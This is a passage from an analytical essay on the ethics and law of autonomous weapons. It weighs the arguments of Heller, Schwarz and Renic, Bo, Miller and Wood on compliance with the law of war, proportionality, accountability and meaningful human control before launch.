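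The rest of the charge is unfair. Schwarz and Renic do not claim that people are superior. They call humanity "an endless disappointment in war" and deny that criticism of autonomous weapons depends on believing that soldiers are even mostly good. Moral principles are not predictions, so it is also odd to complain that one is unfalsifiable. No experiment could refute Heller's own principle that armies should use whatever causes the least unlawful harm.

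His prediction is also harder to refute than he suggests. He says that autonomous weapons will "one day" comply better than soldiers but gives no date, so any failure can be dismissed as coming too early. He allows that he would be wrong if the technology never improved enough, but no one could observe that it never will. His claim about air and sea combat in the near future is easier to test, and he could make it easier still by naming a task, an error rate and a year.

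### Who causes the barbarity

The dispute about evidence stems from a disagreement about why wars become atrocious. Heller writes that Schwarz and Renic see people as the last barrier against unrestrained violence, while he sees them as "precisely the cause of war's barbarity". In the 2023 article, he notes that more than 1,000 civilians were being killed on purpose every year in each of 20 places. He suggests that programmers could build the basic rules of IHL into a weapon so that no commander could make it attack someone it had identified as a civilian. Soldiers can also refuse an unlawful order, but he thinks they are far more likely to obey.

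Schwarz and Renic reply that history also shows what happens when people surrender their judgement to systematic and anonymous processes of violence. They had already argued this in "Crimes of Dispassion", drawing on Kelman's three processes and examples such as the Vietnam body count.

Heller could correctly answer that people also designed the body count. This does little for his case, because people would also design the target lists for autonomous weapons. Replacing the soldier removes his panic and desire for revenge but leaves in place the official who decides who counts as a combatant. A weapon with Heller's built-in rule would spare everyone it classed as a civilian, but if its makers had classed men in loose black clothing as fighters, it would kill them without breaking the rule. A government that meant to massacre civilians could leave the rule out.

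However, the historical cases do not show that machines would make such policies worse. Soldiers carried out the body count policy, and the possibility that they would refuse did not stop it. Schwarz and Renic need evidence that human hesitation has saved many lives in such campaigns, but in most of their examples it failed to do so.

### Fewer errors, more strikes

Heller's test leaves out the number of attacks. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 strikes a month, 10 of them hit the wrong target, and each wrong strike kills three civilians, for a total of 30 deaths. The army then switches to autonomous weapons, which hit the wrong target in only 5 of every 100 strikes. Because the weapons are cheap and find targets quickly, the army launches 300 strikes a month. Fifteen hit the wrong target and kill 45 civilians, so deaths rise by half even though the error rate has halved. With these figures,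 the army would save civilian lives only if it launched fewer than 200 strikes a month.

Each strike in the example could pass Heller's test, because the weapon does better than a soldier would in the same situation. The test does not cover whether the soldier would have attacked at all. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, raises a related worry that mistakes can spread faster when armies choose targets faster. Maven's 80 approvals an hour show that armies have the capacity for many more strikes, but not that commanders have used it in this way.

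The extra strikes might also reduce civilian deaths, by replacing artillery fire that would have killed more people or by ending the war sooner. A lower error rate is a good reason to prefer one weapon to another for an attack that will happen anyway, but it is not enough to predict how many civilians will die over a whole campaign.

Heller accepts similar reasoning about the decision to go to war. In the 2023 article, he says the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they would make it easier for democracies to start wars, by reducing casualties among their own soldiers and among civilians. He replies that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, so the objection is really to modern warfare. That may be so, but a claim that a new weapon will save civilians should still account for the harm done by making war easier to start, even if other weapons share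 that effect.

### Bo's objection about human-machine teams

In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that armies mostly combine people with software, so researchers should study how the combination performs instead of comparing soldiers with machines. People choose and label the training data and decide which patterns make someone a suspect, and the software then influences people's decisions. Schwarz had described something similar in 2021 as a cognitive assemblage, but Bo uses the idea to question whether anyone can separate human errors from machine errors well enough to count them.

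Her example is Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets. A source told the magazine *+972* that he would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. If a civilian died after such a check, the software, the officer and whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough would all have contributed to the mistake. Bo thinks the potential for error is even greater here than with autonomous weapons, because of the speed, the scale and the tolerance of risk. This weakens the case that keeping a person in the loop will protect civilians.

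She also doubts that Heller's comparison can be made at present. Military secrecy hides much of the relevant data, and there are no good statistics on how often people make targeting errors. An accuracy rate measured on a test sample may not hold in a new place against a different enemy. States also have not agreed on how much error is acceptable.

Heller answers that psychologists have studied soldiers' decisions closely enough to show how likely mistakes are in combat, and that armies have extensive records of how well soldiers shoot. The shooting records are relevant because a soldier who aims at the right person can still hit the wrong one, but they do not show how often soldiers choose the wrong target, which was Bo's question. The psychologists' experiments address that question more directly, though an error rate from a shooting range or a simulator has the same weakness as one from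 a software test.

Bo and Heller also disagree about responsibility. Heller argues that gaps in accountability count against autonomous weapons only if they are larger than existing ones, since a soldier who kills civilians through an honest mistake commits no war crime. Bo replies that nobody should treat the present gap as inevitable. Armies often describe the failure of a whole process as a "mistake", and software involves more people, each of whom can believe that someone else was to blame. Accountability matters for preventing civilian harm as well as for justice, because an army that never finds out why a strike went wrong is likely to repeat the error.

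Heller begins his reply on teams by granting that some states will use autonomous weapons as direct replacements for soldiers. He cites a 2024 *New York Times* report about a Ukrainian drone that locked onto a man and then flew itself after him. The passage he quotes shows that software had taken over the flying from a human pilot, but not that software chose the man, so the drone is a doubtful example of an autonomous weapon in the strict sense.

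He otherwise accepts that teams need study, and says evidence should settle whether software helps or hampers people's judgement. He argues that automation bias does harm only when the software is wrong, and that when it is right, the danger is that people will distrust and overrule it. He would keep people in the loop only when we cannot trust the weapon.

A system's reliability varies from one target to the next. A weapon may be right 95 times in 100, and a human operator is there to catch the five errors. An operator with 20 seconds and little information will probably miss them, and Heller is right that human oversight then adds little. But if the operator has enough time and information to catch even two, the operator and weapon together do better than the weapon alone, provided the operator does not also overrule it when it is right.

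## Whether the law of war and human control require a person at the moment of attack

If the law of war calls for judgement that no machine has, a person may be necessary even if they seldom catch a weapon's mistakes. Schwarz and Renic think the law does call for such judgement. Heller thinks that most of the law only requires an attacker to recognise what kind of person or object the target is. They also disagree about when the necessary judgement must be exercised, because a commander might be able to exercise it before launch.

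### Recognition or judgement

Heller describes IHL as dividing the battlefield into paired categories: combatant or civilian, military objective or civilian object, fighting or surrendering. Which category applies usually depends on something visible, not on what anyone intends. An army may attack a soldier in uniform who has no intention of fighting. A soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller calls this the law's "machine logic" and says it enables soldiers to comply. People are bad at reading minds, so they would break the law far more often if following it required them to judge intentions.

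Heller complains that his critics never explain why compliance always takes human judgement. Marta Bo gave the example of software that mistakes a pickup truck for a tank. Heller replies that soldiers also tell the two apart by knowing what each looks like, and often get it wrong. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes the related complaint that critics in general hold autonomous weapons to a standard inconsistent with the rule of distinction as IHL formulates it.

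Heller allows an exception for civilians, who lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. He accepts that it will sometimes take a human to judge whether they are doing so. His example is two boys playing with toy guns. A sensor that can tell plastic from steel would help with the boys, but a farmer may carry a real rifle to guard his animals, and a lookout with only a telephone may be directing mortar fire, so the visible object is poor evidence of what the person is doing. The exception matters little in a tank battle or at sea, but it could cover much of a war against fighters who wear no uniform.

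Schwarz and Renic say that Heller's narrow conception of the law "stacks the odds in favor of machine logics". In their view, IHL and much of the just war tradition developed around human agents and the assumption that they are flawed and fallible. They therefore think that, besides hitting the right targets, following the law requires someone to make a judgement about life and death and take responsibility for it. They add that a machine cannot understand what killing means.

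The lawmakers had human fighters in mind at a time when there were no others. Legislators also wrote traffic law for human drivers, and some have since adapted it to driverless cars. Heller could also agree that IHL addresses people and say that it addresses the commander who launches the weapon. To answer him, Schwarz and Renic would need to name a rule that an army can follow only if a person applies it at the moment of attack, and they do not name one.

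Shany and his co-author Yahli Shereshevsky argue that even if autonomous weapons worked perfectly, their strict compliance with IHL could conflict with the humanitarian ethos behind it. The law permits a great deal of killing, including of uniformed soldiers who pose no immediate threat. A weapon built to attack every lawful target would attack such soldiers even when a person might spare them.

In reply to arguments from compassion, Heller says that refusing to kill when killing is lawful has unintended consequences that are more likely to dehumanize war than to humanize it, especially since compassion comes with biases. Soldiers may well show mercy mostly to people who remind them of themselves. An army that wanted more restraint than the law requires could also build some of it into the weapon, for example by forbidding attacks on anyone who is visibly unarmed. This would save some of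 the same lives as mercy, though it would not reproduce mercy itself, which is a response to a particular person.

### Proportionality

Heller's account suits distinction much better than proportionality. In his rejoinder, he mentions proportionality in his own voice only once, in brackets, when he says that an army may attack a tank carrying wounded soldiers. The two scenarios in his earlier article with Lena Trabucco also concern distinction.

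Software can help an attacker estimate civilian harm by counting people and predicting the effects of a blast. But proportionality requires weighing that harm against the military advantage, which no sensor can detect. A bridge looks the same whether an enemy division will cross it tonight or crossed it yesterday, but destroying it could justify much more risk to civilians in the first case. Even with good estimates of both, someone has to decide how much harm the advantage is worth.

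The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* that deciding whether a risk to civilians is proportionate always takes moral judgement, because the answer depends partly on what is morally at stake in winning the battle. He says the same of military necessity and of the ban on deliberately targeting civilians. In his view, a machine can only follow non-moral substitutes for these principles, such as an instruction to shoot only at armed bipeds in light blue uniforms with no other bipeds close by. He thinks the Israeli army has used a crude numerical substitute for proportionality in Gaza, which lets it put tens of civilians at extreme risk to kill one suspected terrorist.

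A numerical limit still contains a human judgement, which an official has made in advance for a whole class of attacks. Officers in Gaza have also approved individual strikes, so a person's presence at the end does not guarantee a careful decision. Proportionality therefore needs a person, but not necessarily in the last few seconds, since planners of an air strike can weigh the expected harm hours beforehand.

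It does make long, open-ended missions hard to justify, since both the civilian risk and the military advantage can change while the weapon is searching. A commander can weigh an attack on a particular bridge tonight, but he cannot weigh in advance the attacks a weapon will make if he tells it to destroy anything useful to the enemy for the next week.

### Coding ethics into weapons

Some engineers have hoped to build the judgement into the weapon. Ronald Arkin proposed an ethics module containing the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Schwarz criticises this way of thinking in her chapter "Engineering Moral Failure?" in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis (2025).

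She begins with a 1954 warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wiener wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will apply its rules completely literally, so people should examine those rules before letting it decide anything. A machine that can learn will not necessarily decide as they would. An ethics module has the same problem, because fixed rules will miss cases that nobody foresaw, and a program that learns its own rules may learn some that nobody would accept.

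Most of the chapter is about philosophers who think it would be good to relieve soldiers of responsibility for killing. Eric Riesen argues that autonomous weapons protect soldiers from physical danger, psychological harm and moral risk, and that armies therefore ought to use them. Cappuccio and colleagues argue that armies must replace soldiers with autonomous weapons, because only beings with a conscience risk trauma when ordered to kill and reducing war trauma is a moral imperative. Duncan MacIntosh would leave some decisions about whom to kill to a "morally discerning but morally conscienceless machine".

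Schwarz objects that these writers treat the horror of killing as a harm to the killer and overlook the person who dies. The argument she reports from Cappuccio and colleagues is especially open to this objection, because its two premises would also favour using machines for a massacre to spare the perpetrators the trauma. Her objection does not work against Heller, who defends autonomous weapons mainly for the sake of the people they might spare.

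She also argues that a machine cannot take over the responsibility because moral agency is social, and people learn it among others who are as vulnerable as they are. Borrowing from Thomas Beschorner and Florian Krause, she says people imagine possible futures when they decide, can decide unexpectedly, and expect others to judge them. A calculation that optimises an outcome has none of these features. Yet the commander who sets the limits of an attack also imagines what may happen and expects others to judge him. Schwarz's account is therefore a good argument against giving responsibility to an ethics module, but it does not yet show that human control before launch is insufficient.

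### Is the weapon a tool?

Arguments for control before launch usually start from the idea that a weapon carries out its user's intent. Deane Baker takes this view in *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022). According to Schwarz's chapter in Bächle and Bareis, he asks whether autonomous weapons really differ from weaponised animals or private military contractors. Commanders use both without directing their every move and remain responsible for sending them.

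Neither comparison is close. A contractor understands his orders, and a court can try him if he commits a crime. A dog cannot stand trial, but its handler has worked with it for months, and it can attack only people near it. Schwarz does not discuss these differences. She answers that the matter is "more complicated than that", because users of AI-enabled weapons work inside a digital system that affects their own moral agency. She made essentially the same objection to the instrumental view of technology in 2021.

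Schwarz and Renic give a fuller answer to Heller, who compares autonomous weapons with older ones such as the Mark 46, a torpedo that homes in on submarines, and CAPTOR, a mine that detects hostile submarines by sound and launches a torpedo at them. With these weapons too, there is some distance between what the operator intends and what the weapon hits. Schwarz and Renic reply that the AI-enabled weapons that worry critics most will identify targets using a much broader set of parameters and act with much more autonomy. In her chapter, Schwarz accepts that CAPTOR-like systems are technically autonomous and sets them aside.

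That limits her argument to a narrower group of weapons than the usual definition covers, and she and Renic do not say how many parameters are too many. Where a weapon operates probably matters more than the number of parameters. CAPTOR is used in the deep sea against submarines, nearly all of which are military. A weapon that searches a town for fighters will mostly encounter people it must not attack, even if it uses few parameters.

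Heller also compares the use of autonomous weapons to reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot at a place where the enemy may be hiding, without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic answer that such a soldier still understands what a human target is and what it means to kill one, and that he can take responsibility for the violence, which an autonomous weapon cannot do.

They compare the soldier with the weapon, but the relevant comparison is with the person who launches it. Like the soldier, that person knows what killing means, but has no contact with the place at the moment of the attack. The soldier can stop if he hears a child crying, while the person who launched the weapon may be an hour away from it and no longer able to call it back.

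### Wood's anti-tank weapon

Nathan Wood (2026) of Hamburg University of Technology makes a more detailed case for control before launch. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, published online in November 2025, he argues that a person can have meaningful control even over an out-of-the-loop weapon. For him, control depends on people setting the rules the weapon follows when it fires. He thinks that requiring human control over every individual attack would be a disguised ban, and would also forbid anti-missile systems that few people object to.

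Some limits come from the hardware. A short-range weapon cannot reach a distant city, and one armed with only a grenade cannot destroy a tall building. The user sets further limits by choosing where and when the weapon operates and what its sensors must detect before it attacks.

Wood's main example is a weapon that finds tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. To avoid hitting those, the user can keep the weapon away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks are still in the field. Where tanks and heavy civilian vehicles mix, she can require a match from a visual sensor as well, or give the weapon a list of markings it must not attack.

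Suppose ten tractors work in an area all day, and each has a one in a hundred chance of being out at night. A daytime attack puts ten tractors at risk, while a night attack puts an average of 0.1 at risk. The weapon is no better at recognising a tractor at night, so the whole improvement comes from the user's knowledge of when farmers work. If the fighting has driven them to harvest in the dark, the user's precaution fails, and the weapon cannot detect the change.

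Wood would say that the user still had control if the weapon hit a tractor. He compares the user to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building the enemy is firing from, knowing that civilians may be inside. The soldier controls the grenade even though he cannot control everything it does. Nobody fully controls the outcome of any weapon, so an occasional mistake does not prove that the user lacked control.

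One of the argument's two explicit assumptions is that states and companies act in good faith and try to obey the law. Wood says that if they didn't, no rules would matter. But many armies fall between good faith and lawlessness. They mean to comply, but they are in a hurry and want to use the weapon they have paid for. Rules about where and when to launch are most useful for these armies, but good intentions will not ensure that the armies follow the rules.

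The other assumption is that the weapon does not learn in the field. If it did, a user could no longer rely on what she knew about its limits at launch. Updates between missions, which Schwarz raised with the Lords, are a milder version of the problem. Miller agrees that a weapon may be fairly predictable if it cannot learn during a mission, and that unpredictability reduces human control without necessarily ending it. He would still prohibit weapons that leave the human out of the loop, but would accept some human-supervised weapons under restrictive conditions.

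Tanks are also unusually easy targets to describe because they are large, loud and nearly always military, whereas a civilian and a fighter out of uniform may give the same sensor readings. Wood compares autonomous weapons with anti-tank mines, which he thinks armies can clearly use without moral wrong. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but the treaty that bans them does not cover anti-tank mines. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would allow Wood's weapon and forbid the ones that Schwarz fears most.

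### Guidance control

Wood and Schwarz both draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's concept of guidance control. A person has guidance control over an act when it comes from a mechanism that is her own and that responds to reasons, so that a good enough reason to act differently could change what she does. She can have this control even if she could not have done otherwise in the actual situation. This supports Wood's argument, because someone can then have guidance control over a launch even if she cannot call the weapon back.

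Schwarz and Wood disagree about what the mechanism is. For Schwarz, it is the person's own process of making moral decisions, free from undue influence. Wood also applies the concept to devices. His example is his office thermostat, which he sets to 72 degrees Fahrenheit and which then turns the heating on and off without him. He says he has guidance control over the thermostat and the resulting temperature.

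Wood then argues against Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who hold that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. He imagines a thermostat that learns how warm he feels and cools the room when he wears a thick sweater. One day he is expecting a colleague who may fall ill in the cold, but the thermostat has no information about this and lowers the temperature anyway. Wood says that he was still in control of the thermostat and simply failed in his duty to his colleague. He also replies that international law does not require any weapon to respond to moral reasons in this way.

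Wood is right that forgetting a colleague is different from losing control of a thermostat. But he knew about the colleague and could have worked out what the thermostat would do. Schwarz worries about users who cannot work out what a weapon will do, because its program classifies people by features nobody has identified. Wood himself says that users must know a system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. A trained user could probably know that much about a weapon that responds to radar and engine noise, but is much less likely to know it about a neural network that picks people out of a crowd.

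Wood's idea of control is also easier to satisfy than Schwarz's. He says that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over it but is using it negligently and criminally. On this view, a government could keep its promise of meaningful human control and still use its weapons recklessly. Other rules, such as the duty to take precautions, would have to protect civilians.

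Wood cites Schwarz's 2021 article in his notes, among works that demand meaningful human control, though she is not his main target. This description of her position is only partly accurate, because she values the concept as a legal safeguard but doubts that anyone can have the control that morality requires over AI-enabled weapons. She states this doubt more strongly in her chapter than in the 2021 article, writing that "it is not possible to viably and meaningfully exercise moral responsibility" in an accelerated, AI-enabled process of targeting. To refute her, Wood would have to show that her reasons for doubt are mistaken. He partly does so, since someone who plans an attack hours ahead does not face the time pressure she describes.

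Schwarz's chapter and her reply to Heller came out before Wood's article, so neither responds to it. The chapter does mention the idea that people can exercise control when they design a weapon or set its parameters. Schwarz says the goalposts have shifted considerably since 2018, when human control tended to mean that a person made the final decision to fire. She doesn't explain there why an earlier decision could not be responsible.

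Wood agrees with Schwarz about software that recommends targets to people. He warns that users may defer to it until they stop acting as moral agents, even though they still approve every strike. He calls such systems "will-offloading". He thinks autonomous weapons, by contrast, can extend the user's will, because the user has to think the attack through before launch.

The contrast is less clear in practice, because the planner in his example needs to know where the tanks are and when the farmers go home. If she gets this information from targeting software and accepts it without much thought, the automation bias that Schwarz describes has affected the attack before the weapon is launched.
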